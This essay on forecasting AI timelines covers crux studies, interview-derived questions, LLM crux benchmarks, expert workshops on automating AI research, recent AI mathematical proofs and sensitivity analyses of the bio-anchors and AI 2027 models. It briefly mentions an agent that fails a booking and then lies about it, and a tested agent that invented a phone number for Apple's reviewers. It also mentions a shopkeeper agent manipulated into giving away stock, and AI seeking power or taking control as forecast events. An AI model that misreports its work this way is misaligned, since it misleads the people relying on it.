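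| AI writes and releases better AI-writing software without being asked | 10% / 2% | 30% / 21% | 0.21% / 0.10% |

The questions about economic growth and about the articles and apps had no value of information for the median person in either group. More than half of the participants saw no clear connection between 4% growth and the risk from AI, and several remarked that the American economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s. The sceptics were slightly more confident of success in coding than the concerned group, and success would not have changed the sceptics' minds.

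A question can be a weak crux for risk and still be a strong one for timelines. Both groups were already confident that powerful AI would exist by 2100, so a breakthrough in 2029 could do little to change that forecast, though it might greatly affect whether they expected powerful AI in 2035 or 2070. The table shows that impressive capabilities alone would not have persuaded these sceptics that AI was dangerous. FRI did not ask for dates conditional on these events, so the table doesn't show whether such capabilities would have changed the sceptics' timelines.

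At least one of these events has now happened. The list of mathematical problems included the unsolved Millennium Prize problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026, found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The criteria require a panel to agree that the key pieces came from an AI system, but this looks like a clear "yes".

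The sceptics had given this event twice the probability that the concerned group had, so its occurrence, taken alone, favours the sceptics as forecasters by 2 to 1. Most people would guess that it favours the concerned group. The evidence is weak because these were ten-minute forecasts made in 2023. The participants also said beforehand that a "yes" would hardly change their estimates of the risk. FRI could now ask them whether it did, which would be a rare test of how well people predict how they will revise their own estimates.

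Participants may not predict well how their own forecasts would change. FRI asked, in both a ten-minute and a one-hour format, whether AI would cause two disasters within three years, the second at least ten times as large as the first. In the ten-minute version, the median concerned participant said that this would raise the risk of catastrophe to 37%. In the one-hour version, the median was 17%, lower than the group's starting estimate, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Because each group had only 11 people, most of the rankings of cruxes were also too uncertain to distinguish one question from the next.

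### Agreeing about capability and disagreeing about effects

The project's most useful result for timelines comes from its longer-term questions. FRI defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance of being developed by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. FRI also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future and have at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three sceptics answered "never".

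People who agree about what AI will be able to do this century can therefore be four centuries apart on when it will take control of events. The sceptics expected a delay because a long tail of important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and because AI's physical abilities would lag behind its cognitive ones. They also gave a 20% chance, compared with the concerned group's 4%, that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely used, for example because of its cost or a collective decision. Narayanan and Kapoor gave similar reasons two years later.

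The two groups also disagreed about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2071. The concerned group's median probability was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. The disagreement could be about when powerful AI will arrive or about how it will affect the economy. Their answers to the powerful-AI question don't show which, because someone who expects such AI in 2035 and someone who expects it in 2095 could both have answered 90%.

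A rough calculation suggests that much of the disagreement is about AI's effects. Assuming that growth this fast requires powerful AI, the concerned group's 43% implies at least a 43% chance of such growth if powerful AI arrives by 2070. If the sceptics agreed with that and still gave the growth only a 2% chance, they would have to give powerful AI by 2070 less than a 5% chance (0.02/0.43). Almost all of their 90% would then fall in the last 30 years of the century, which is hard to believe. The calculation is rough because it treats each group's medians as one person's opinions.

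A cleaner method is to ask both sides for economic forecasts conditional on the same level of AI capability at the same date. If their forecasts converge, they were disagreeing about how fast AI will improve, and capability tests can help settle that. If the gap remains, they disagree about AI's economic effects, and it is more useful to watch how companies and governments use AI.

Participants can also say which kind of progress would change their timelines. In follow-up interviews, two sceptics said they would revise their views on AI progress if AI could learn from sensory data in ways similar to how humans do, because they expected only limited gains from reading text. Their answer is close to a capability forecast that their position depends on, and it would need only a deadline and a test to be checkable.

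Participants within both groups also disagreed about whether such growth would make a catastrophe more likely. Ten of the 22 thought it would, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. The growth question was among those most likely to push the two groups further apart, even though it was more informative to the concerned group than any question due by 2030.

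### Better questions from interviews

FRI's conditional trees study, which overlapped with this project, tested whether interviews produce better questions than the ones people already forecast. McCaslin and colleagues wrote 75 questions based on events suggested in interviews with three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how the answer would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

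McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 had a higher value of information than any of the popular ones. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in 40. Among questions due between 2050 and 2070, they were on average 11 times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

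The best five of each kind appear below. The percentages compare each question with learning for certain whether AI will cause extinction.

| From the interviews | Value | From the platforms | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% | Success of "superalignment" | 0.28% |
| AI systems deprive many people of assets, votes or freedom of movement | 3.55% | A bet on whether a computer will pass the Turing test | 0.27% |
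| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% | Brain emulation | 0.23% |
| Developers try to shut down an AI that seeks power | 1.59% | Parity between human and machine intelligence | 0.14% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 1.37% | Restrictions on computing power | 0.13% |

These forecasters expected to learn almost nothing about extinction from the Turing test or human–machine parity, which many people think of first when they discuss timelines. They expected revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI, to be at least six times as informative as either. Revenue measures how much people pay to use AI, which is closer to the adoption that sceptics care about.

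The ninefold difference is somewhat less impressive because platform users choose questions that interest them, and nobody had selected those questions for how informative they are about extinction. The average also covers only eight raters, so one or two of them could heavily influence it. All eight were relatively sceptical about the risk, so the ranking reflects what would change sceptics' views.

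The first row of the table also shows that value of information doesn't account for how early an answer comes. Mass deaths caused by AI would greatly change a forecast of extinction because an event that severe is already close to extinction. The easiest way to get a high score is therefore to choose an event just before the outcome. For timelines, "Will AI do most of a programmer's job by 2029?" would score well as a question about whether the automated coder arrives in 2030, but would leave only a year to act on the answer. Anyone ranking questions this way should first decide when they need the answer.

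The interviews also took a lot of work. McCaslin and colleagues conducted more than 20, wrote detailed criteria for all 75 questions and then collected the conditional forecasts. They now recommend writing only one or two questions per interview. They found that nearly half of the platforms' AI questions concerned the acceleration of AI, compared with about a third of the questions from the interviews. Someone studying timelines could therefore start from existing questions more easily than someone studying risk.

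### How the tournament's early forecasts turned out

One reader of FRI's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the failure to persuade superforecasters was strong evidence against the concerned group. The reader reasoned that a complicated argument probably isn't good enough if it can't persuade smart people with good forecasting records. The strength of this reasoning depends on how well superforecasters predict AI, and most of the evidence for their skill comes from geopolitical questions that are settled within two years.

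FRI ran the earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with both superforecasters and experts. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. FRI also asked both groups when an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters said 2035 and the experts said 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

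FRI followed up on the tournament's near-term forecasts in September 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a brief secondary account, both groups had greatly underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that occurred. Such large errors on questions due within three years weaken the claim that superforecasters' general record should settle disputes about how fast AI will improve.

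These results do not establish that the people most worried about AI are better forecasters. The more worried group was closer on the olympiad, though still five years too late, and the sceptics were closer on the famous mathematical problems the following year. The worried group in the tournament also consisted of AI experts, who might have done better simply because they knew the field. Separating the effect of expertise from that of worry would require comparing the accuracy of people with similar expertise but different views of the long run.

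Even if one side clearly forecast capabilities better, the dispute about effects would remain open. These sceptics' low estimates rested partly on slow adoption and the difficulty of killing everyone, and olympiad medals are not evidence about either. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much anyone should defer to the side that proves right about 2030 when forecasting 2100.

### Can AI find the cruxes?

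If language models could find good cruxes, they would save much of the work of interviews. Two studies in 2026 tested whether they could do this on ordinary forecasting questions, and the results were discouraging.

The first was CruxBench, which scores a model's questions by how far their answers move a prediction market. Dai and colleagues used 293 Polymarket questions and gave the eight models up to ten news articles for each, with no web search. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with market movements around the answers to its questions averaging 0.016 bits of information, compared with 0.007 bits at randomly chosen times. The only other models that did significantly better than random timing were Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Someone who picked the times of the largest market movements in hindsight could have scored 0.129 bits.

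The models' scores correlated closely (0.90) with their general ability, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index. Eight models is a small sample, but if the pattern holds, the much stronger models released since should do better. The proposed questions also helped forecasters somewhat. When Dai and colleagues told three other models the answers to Opus 4.6's questions, the average squared error of those models' forecasts fell from 0.198 to 0.176.

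Small differences in wording mattered a great deal. For a market on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year, Opus 4.6 wrote a question about whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek V3.1 wrote one about whether they would arrest and charge one. When the police arrested two suspects, the market moved by 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later and moved it by only 0.002 bits, because traders already knew about the arrests. Questions about AI have the same problem if they depend on official confirmation. People who follow the industry may revise their views long before annual productivity statistics show an effect.

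In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model can predict what its own forecasts will depend on. They had models forecast 59 college basketball games, nine times each, and 15 events from the forecasting platform Metaculus, about 30 times each. They then compared pairs of forecasts of the same event and extracted the factual questions on which the two differed. Separately, they asked a model to predict those questions without seeing any of the forecasts.

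The two lists had little in common. After grouping questions that meant nearly the same thing, Reber and colleagues found that only 13% of the groups for a typical basketball game contained questions from both lists, compared with 39% if the questions had been shuffled between the lists at random. On Metaculus the figures were 40% and 71%. Because the overlap was below chance, the model was systematically asking about different things. For one game it predicted that free throws might be decisive, while the forecasts actually differed over matters such as how many turnovers a team had forced in an earlier game. Asking for more specific questions narrowed the gap by about a third.

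The result held across four families of models, but most of the models tested were small. The model making the predictions for Metaculus also lacked the web searches that the forecasts relied on, though for basketball it had all the same scouting reports. Reber and colleagues counted every crux equally, so the ones the model missed may have been mostly minor. They also didn't test whether the cruxes they extracted help people forecast better.

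For now, someone who wants an AI's help finding the cruxes of a view on AI timelines should have it write a dozen or so separate forecasts and look for where the forecasts disagree. On Metaculus, comparing twelve forecasts of an event typically produced about five distinct cruxes. Forecasts written by people could be compared in the same way. FRI's participants explained many of their forecasts, and the points on which those explanations conflict may show what divides the participants better than the cruxes they named when asked.

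## Attempts by opponents to agree on a deciding test

FRI's participants were arguing about risk. In 2025, people on both sides of the timelines debate began looking for their own tests, first in print and then in person.

### Newman's two scenarios

Steve Newman, who chairs the Golden Gate Institute for AI, made an early attempt in January 2025. In *Are we on the brink of AGI?*, Newman (2025) described the slowest and fastest paths to AGI that seemed defensible, then looked for differences between them that the public could see. The post also appeared on the forum LessWrong as *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* Newman defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including any new jobs that appear.

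In the slow scenario, reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, keep improving, but only at self-contained problems with clear right answers. Scientists and programmers learn to separate such problems from the rest of their work and hand them to AI. The rest takes as long as before, so the gain is limited. Even inside the AI companies, AI only doubles the pace at which people search for the next breakthrough. By 2035 AI is at least as much a part of daily life as the smartphone, but it hasn't drastically changed how the world works.

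In the fast scenario, synthetic training data works well, so companies can use computing power to make up for scarce data and talent. AI tools speed up the people who build AI tools, and the gains compound. Newman expected an awkward period in which AI would be superhuman at mathematics and coding but still poor at tasks such as setting a research agenda. Companies would get through it by running so many experiments that they found ways forward by chance. Even on this path, Newman found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028.

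Both scenarios therefore pass through a stage at which AI is brilliant at well-defined problems and weak at deciding what to work on. To tell them apart, Newman listed things that should happen on the fast path, with major progress on many of them in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026:

- Reasoning models keep improving and begin to succeed at tasks without clear right answers.
- AI takes on work that doesn't fit in a chat window, such as drafting a marketing campaign from a company's own files.
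- AI systems make fewer silly mistakes and become harder to trick.
- People widely use agents (AI systems that pursue a goal on their own) for tasks lasting hours, and find the results worth the wait and the cost.
- Adoption spreads beyond enthusiasts.
- A larger model brings broad gains, like those from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.
- Spending on data centres continues to grow geometrically.
- At least one breakthrough a year matches the arrival of reasoning models, preferably one that lets AI learn continuously.

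As of late 2026, the evidence is mixed. AI's results in mathematics have gone well beyond the benchmark scores that Newman had in mind, and agents attempt much longer jobs. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues describe two examples in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. Claude agents wrote a compiler that could build the core of the Linux operating system, at a cost of about $20,000. Hundreds of GPT-5.2 agents wrote a web browser in a week, though it could show only simple sites and was far from ready for release. The world's AI computing capacity has also kept growing, doubling every seven months according to Epoch AI data cited in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*

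Progress on robustness and open-ended work has been slower. Journalists at the Wall Street Journal talked a Claude-based shopkeeper into giving away all its stock. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering but made little progress on the questions.

This pattern counts against AGI by about 2028, because Newman expected nearly every indicator to move by now if AGI was that close. It is much weaker evidence against a median forecast in the 2030s. Newman also warned against reading too much into slow adoption in the wider economy, which would fit the fast scenario as long as it didn't hold up AI development. Newman thought the most important question was how much AI was speeding up AI research, which people outside the leading companies might not be able to see.

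### Two days at Georgetown

People from AI companies, government, universities and civil society discussed that question in July 2025 at a closed workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They included Thomas Larsen from *AI 2027*, Sayash Kapoor from the normal-technology side, and Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic. The three later recalled in Asterisk that the participants had spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term. "We were all quite surprised when the effort failed," they wrote.

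The workshop's participants didn't disagree about what was already happening. Its report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), mentions a successful machine-learning researcher who used AI to do some well-chosen tasks in 30 minutes instead of hours, and an employee of a leading AI company who had used it to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models. Most participants expected such uses to increase. But they often talked past one another about what would follow, because they had different pictures of how automation proceeds, four of which the report describes.

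| Model | Early on | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI does a small part of the research and makes it perhaps 20% more productive | AI takes over harder work, bottlenecks give way, and research becomes 10, 100, then 1,000 times as productive |
| Fizzle | AI does a growing share of the research, as in an explosion | The research yields too little to keep the improvement compounding, and capabilities level off fairly early |
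| Amdahl's law | AI speeds up some work, such as writing code and running experiments | AI still can't do other work, such as devising whole research programmes, and that work sets the pace |
| Expanding pie | AI takes over some tasks, and progress may be very rapid | Further progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, so people remain central |

The second column explains much of the trouble. If AI does a share *s* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole project goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. Automating a sixth of the work gives the 20% boost in the table, automating half doubles the pace, and automating 90% makes it ten times as fast. In an explosion *s* keeps rising toward 100%, whereas under Amdahl's law it stops at some lower level. If it stops at 80%, research will still become five times as fast, and nobody could tell from the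 speed-up along the way that *s* was going to stop rising. METR's estimate in November 2026 that Anthropic's AI models were improving about twice as fast as before is therefore compatible with all four models.

Learning of an obstacle doesn't settle the disagreement either. At the time of the workshop, the best models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the computer and predict that performance would catch up once engineers improved that software.

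Rapid progress in AI is just as ambiguous. As AI takes over more research tasks, one side expects each newly automated task to help automate the next. The other side suspects that companies are automating the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, so rapid progress only means they will sooner reach the tasks that are harder to describe and check. Toner and colleagues concluded that it would be difficult to decide between the two views in advance using evidence.

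### What the workshop proposed to measure

The participants nevertheless wanted more data, and Toner and colleagues list 14 indicators.

| Kind | Indicators | Main strength and weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Broad capabilities | Completing tasks that take people a long time; handling "messy" tasks with vague instructions and a lot of context; picking up new facts and skills on the fly | They may give early warning, but are hard to define precisely |
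| Benchmarks for AI research | Software and hardware engineering; conducting experiments; proposing ideas; strategy and leadership | They are repeatable and may give early warning, but differ from real work |
| Signs inside AI companies | How research spending is split; whom companies hire and lay off; the size and difficulty of tasks they give to AI; which tasks research involves; the gap between internal and public models; the pace of research progress; researchers' own impressions | They reflect real use, but may come late and reveal trade secrets |

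They marked three of these as both especially valuable and easy to collect: the length of tasks AI can complete, the pace of research progress, and researchers' impressions. Learning skills while working, which Newman had also singled out, was valuable but harder to measure. In January 2026 AI systems still could not accumulate skills from one task to the next as people do.

Toner and colleagues gave neither mark to changes in the tasks that research involves, even though this indicator distinguishes most directly between an explosion and an expanding pie. The pie is expanding if researchers keep finding new work that only they can do, rather than just having fewer tasks left.

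Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for proposing ideas or for strategy and leadership, the last abilities AI would need before it could do the whole job. Data on those abilities may not appear until shortly before full automation. As a partial substitute, they suggested measuring how quickly AI moves from engineering to experiments and then to ideas. If each step takes less time than the one before, the last step may be close.

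### A list of agreements instead

After the workshop, Carlini brought together Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan, Daniel Kokotajlo, Larsen and Eli Lifland to write down what they agreed on. Their joint essay, published in November 2025, makes the failure at Georgetown less surprising. The *AI 2027* authors expect a dramatic acceleration only around the time that AI can do all of AI research. Before then, their causal story and the normal-technology story lead to much the same predictions.

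A reader who commented on the essay tried to find the boundary by asking whether AI would still count as normal technology if, by 2027, it did 60–70% of the tasks in AI research but people still had to supply the creative ideas. By the authors' description of partial automation, both sides could answer yes, so this result would favour neither side, even though it would look dramatic to most outsiders.

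Several of the essay's shared forecasts are too weak to be proven wrong. For example, the essay says a single AI system might possibly sweep existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 without being tuned for each test. Recent results point that way. In April 2026 Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues wrote that AI had begun to reach the top of most major benchmarks and that many of the replacements were close to being topped too. But the essay gave no probability, and no outcome can disprove a forecast that something is "possible".

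They were as cautious about everyday tasks. None of them would be very surprised if at the end of 2029 AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. They imagined an agent that gets lost on the site, fails to make the booking and then lies about it. An agent that Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 was impressive but not yet reliable. It got a simple iPhone app into Apple's App Store with very little help, but invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers.

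Despite this agreement, the two sides differed on how long such flaws would last. The *AI 2027* team thought they would plausibly disappear within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected them to last much longer. The two sides could test this by writing a question about how often agents fail at a fixed set of errands in 2030, to which they could assign clearly different probabilities.

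The essay's clearest test is still Narayanan and Kapoor's concession that strong AGI within a decade would prove their view wrong. The *AI 2027* side made no matching concession. If AI has neither automated AI research nor reached superintelligence by late 2035, that side will have been wrong about something it considered probable, but many versions of its scenario will remain possible with later dates.

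### The forecast about discovery

Both sides also made a bolder forecast, that in early 2029 the world would probably still look basically as it did in 2025. People would still do most jobs, and AI would not be able to "independently discover new science". AI's results in mathematics have already cast doubt on that last claim, more than two years before the forecast date.

In April 2026 it still looked fairly safe. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) described programs that formulated a conjecture, proved it and checked the proof with minimal human help, but no single result was a major breakthrough. In May, according to The Decoder, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős proposed in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof.

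In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even slightly improving on the standard approximations is extremely hard. In "The Mathocalypse", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

In both cases, the AI found the central argument and people helped confirm that it was correct. To judge how independently the AI worked, you would also need to know who chose the problem, how many attempts failed and whether anyone steered the search, none of which you can learn from the finished proof.

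People played a larger and better documented part in November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. By Alpöge's account, he aimed the work at combining two ideas from a simpler setting and guided Claude to the right place to apply them. Claude then supplied crucial steps, including the length of a chain of transformations on which the argument depends, and "far outpaced" him near the end. Alpöge acknowledged that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof is sound. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) checked all 175,187 of its files by computer, then used a second, independently written program to check everything the main theorems rely on.

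Few people expected the proof so soon. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* mentions forecasters who had thought the problem would stand until 2035. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that people and AI together might solve it by 2050. But many mathematicians see the proof as joint work by humans and AI, which makes it a poor example of independent discovery by AI.

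A less famous result from August is a better example. Anthropic staff asked Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it found something new about the zeros of the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about. Claude then offered to write up the findings and recommended that a human number theorist check them. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, people contributed little more than encouragement. They also set the task and examined the result, but supervisors do the same for doctoral students whose discoveries we call independent.

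Other cases fall in between. In September, Kakaes reported in *Transformation* that 10,000 "autonomous" OpenAI agents had found a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The agents worked under mathematicians' direction. Whether their work counts as independent depends on how much direction the mathematicians gave, and the joint essay sets no limit.

The essay doesn't define "science" either. It makes no exception for mathematics, and a new theorem is new knowledge by any standard. On that reading, the August result is enough to falsify the forecast, because the forecast was about what AI would be *able* to do.

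The narrower reading, in which science means learning about the physical world, is reasonable. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the need for real-world feedback to hold AI back, but a mathematician needs no laboratory and a computer can check every step of a proof, so under their theory AI has its best chance in mathematics. Mathematics also involves more than proofs, and The Algorithmic Bridge quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company's Astra model wasn't building new branches of the subject. On the narrower reading, the mathematical results don't settle the forecast.

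More precise wording might not have avoided the argument altogether. A January 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer its author had decided that the prediction was clearly wrong, then looked more closely and found the case more ambiguous. Still, the joint forecast was much less specific. It needed a definition of "independently", a list of eligible fields and someone to rule on disputes.

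The failure of a shared forecast can count more against one side than the other. The *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely" with this picture of early 2029. Suppose they had given independent discovery by then a 40% chance, while Narayanan and Kapoor had given it 10%. Both would have forecast "no", yet a "yes" would favour the faster view by 4 to 1 and move an undecided onlooker from 50–50 to 80–20. These numbers are only illustrative. Neither side published probabilities for this forecast, so nobody can calculate how much the mathematical results should count.

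### Whether any evidence could decide in advance

This suggests a flaw in the search at Georgetown. The participants wanted strongly held disagreements, which people notice most easily when one side says an event will happen and the other says it won't. But a useful test only needs the two sides to assign different probabilities to the same result, and in conversation, people who would say 10% and 40% can sound as if they agree. The workshop was also short, though even FRI's participants, who had eight weeks, found few questions that would bring the two groups closer together.

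Jang's *Underdetermination at the frontier* treats the impasse as a case of the Duhem–Quine problem and illustrates it with an example from astronomy. Urbain Le Verrier, who had explained the odd orbit of Uranus by an unseen planet, Neptune, tried the same explanation for Mercury and named the supposed planet Vulcan. Vulcan didn't exist, and Einstein's theory eventually accounted for Mercury's orbit. Jang argues that nobody could have known beforehand which of the two explanations would succeed, and that evidence about self-improving AI likewise can't decide the question in time.

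Toner and colleagues claimed only that deciding would be difficult, and the two astronomical cases support that claim better than Jang's. In each case, the extra assumption implied a planet that astronomers could look for, so they could test the assumption long before anyone had settled whether Newton's laws needed replacing.

People can also derive predictions from the excuses raised at the workshop. Someone who blames clumsy software for AI's trouble with a mouse can predict how well AI should do within a year of getting better software. Someone who thinks companies have automated only the easy tasks can help draw a random sample of a research team's work, including the messy parts, and predict which tasks AI will still fail at two years later. The second test is possible in principle, but it would require a company to cooperate by giving access to its team's work.

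Toner and colleagues thought data could help with a related dispute, about whether AI that can automate AI research would be good at much else. They proposed measuring whether AI needs less data to learn a new task as more AI research is automated. If it does, its abilities should spread quickly to other fields. Otherwise, AI companies might automate their own research well before AI transforms anything outside them.

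Some participants can already name results that would change their minds. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research and a co-author of the workshop report, wrote in the title of a post that he would "radically shorten" his timelines if Anthropic's Mythos model really had made employees four times as productive. Earlier, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gave Anthropic's prediction about a 6% chance, wished that the company had also made intermediate predictions, and worked out what would have to happen along the way for the prediction to come true. These tests could persuade someone to adopt an earlier date, but they might not persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect other bottlenecks to remain even if researchers become much more productive.

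The pessimistic conclusion therefore holds for the evidence people discuss most, which is how much of the research AI does and how much that speeds it up, because the rival models make similar predictions about both until late in the process. Nobody has shown that the conclusion holds for tests of each model's assumptions, since the two camps have not yet tried such tests together.

The joint essay ended with a promise of continued work on metrics to distinguish the two futures, but no joint set appears to have been published by early December 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan instead helped to launch CRUX, a project that tests AI on long, messy tasks, while Kokotajlo and Lifland continued updating their timelines model. The CRUX team includes Newman and the workshop report's lead author, Helen Toner. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that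 their known position on self-improvement might influence their work, and said they would like "adversarial collaborators" on the core team in future. The study they were introducing had 24 authors, none of whom had worked on *AI 2027*.

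## Finding the assumptions that drive a timelines model

The forecasting model that Kokotajlo and Lifland kept updating offers another way to find the assumptions a forecast depends on, without asking people what would change their minds. Once a forecaster has written a view down as a mathematical model, anyone can do a sensitivity analysis by changing one input, holding the rest fixed, and seeing how far the predicted date moves. If it moves a lot, the forecast depends heavily on that input, whether or not the forecaster had noticed.

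### Biological anchors

The best-known timelines model of the early 2020s was the "biological anchors" report, which Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. It compares the computing power needed to train an AGI with how fast the supply is growing. It measures supply as effective compute, the computing power developers can buy multiplied by how efficiently their algorithms use it. Cotra estimated the amount required by taking a weighted average of several guesses, or anchors. One was based on the computation done by a human brain, and another on that done by all animal brains over the course of evolution. The result was a median date in the early 2050s.

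Kokotajlo, who expected AGI much sooner, spent a few months changing the settings in the spreadsheet version to values he found more plausible. One setting, the training requirement, accounted for most of his difference with Cotra. In 2021 he isolated it in a post called "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute", where he asked what people could have built in 2020 with a trillion times as much computing power (an OOM is an order of magnitude, or factor of ten). He gave five concrete examples, so that people who had never opened Cotra's report could argue about whether any of them would amount to AGI.

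This was a good crux but not a checkable forecast, because nobody could run the experiment. Events have since tested a weaker version of it. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) cites Epoch AI data showing that effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year. At that rate it has grown more than a millionfold since 2020, and strong AGI hasn't arrived. Anyone who thought in 2020 that a millionfold increase would probably be enough should now move that probability to higher compute requirements.

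Alexander's review also shows which of Cotra's inputs were wrong. She was close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper. But she assumed better algorithms would make training 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors in the same direction, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, a third of the actual rate.

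A simplified version of the model shows how much this matters. Suppose AGI needs a trillion times the effective compute of 2020, and the growth rate stays constant.

| Inputs | Growth per year | Years from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's growth rates | 3.6× | 22 |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3× | 13 |
| All growth rates corrected | 10.7× | 12 |
| Cotra's growth rates, but AGI needs only a millionfold increase | 3.6× | 11 |

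Correcting algorithmic progress removes nearly all of the error from the growth rate. The last row shows why Kokotajlo cared so much about the training requirement. Alexander concluded that the anchors hardly mattered, because keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the date. These findings are compatible because Kokotajlo wanted to move the middle of the distribution, and dropping the extreme anchors leaves it where it was.

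Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one paper, which measured how much less computing power programs needed between 2012 and 2019 to match an early image classifier. The requirement halved about every 16 months, a gain in efficiency of 68% a year. Cotra lowered this to 30%, partly because researchers can improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on a broad goal. Later research found that the measured rate can vary tenfold between an easy task, where researchers have already found most of the improvements, and a hard one. Cotra had said that she spent the least time on this component.

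A sensitivity analysis didn't catch this, even though Cotra told readers which inputs mattered most and let them try their own values. The model still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that it treated important inputs as single numbers with no uncertainty. A sensitivity analysis can also miss a problem if the range of values tried is too narrow. In the stripped-down model, varying algorithmic progress between 20% and 50% a year moves the date by less than four years. The true value was far outside that range, and using it moves the date by more than eight years.

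Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which also accounts for AI speeding up its own development, gives 2030 when all the growth rates are corrected. Alexander finds this encouraging for forecasters because most of the structure was right. A reader of his review suggested that if Cotra had started with a higher estimate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted other inputs, without meaning to deceive anyone, until the answer again seemed reasonable. Outsiders can't check this, but if it is true, the input with the most influence on the model's output did not determine her forecast.

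### The curve in AI 2027's model

*AI 2027* came with a timelines model, built mainly by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic. It predicted when a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger version of the automated coder, would arrive. The simpler of its two methods started from an 80% time horizon of about 15 minutes in early 2025 and extended the trend until it reached the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic put that horizon at 1.5 months of human work, and Lifland put it at ten years.

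The forecasters gave a probability of roughly 40–45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, and the third about 3.6. These times form a geometric series, so infinitely many doublings take a total of 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting length.

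The next table varies only how much the doubling time shrinks with each doubling, assuming 2,000 working hours in a year. It leaves out the further acceleration the model added for AI's help with research.

| Each doubling is shorter by | Months to reach 1.5 months of work | Months to reach ten years of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (plain exponential) | 45 | 73 |
| 5% | 36 | 51 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 |

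With Lifland's threshold, raising the shrinkage from 0% to 10% brings the date forward by three years. It also makes the choice of threshold matter much less. Choosing ten years instead of 1.5 months moves the date by more than two years under plain exponential growth, but by only eight months with 10% shrinkage. A strong assumption in one part of a model can therefore hide great uncertainty about another part.

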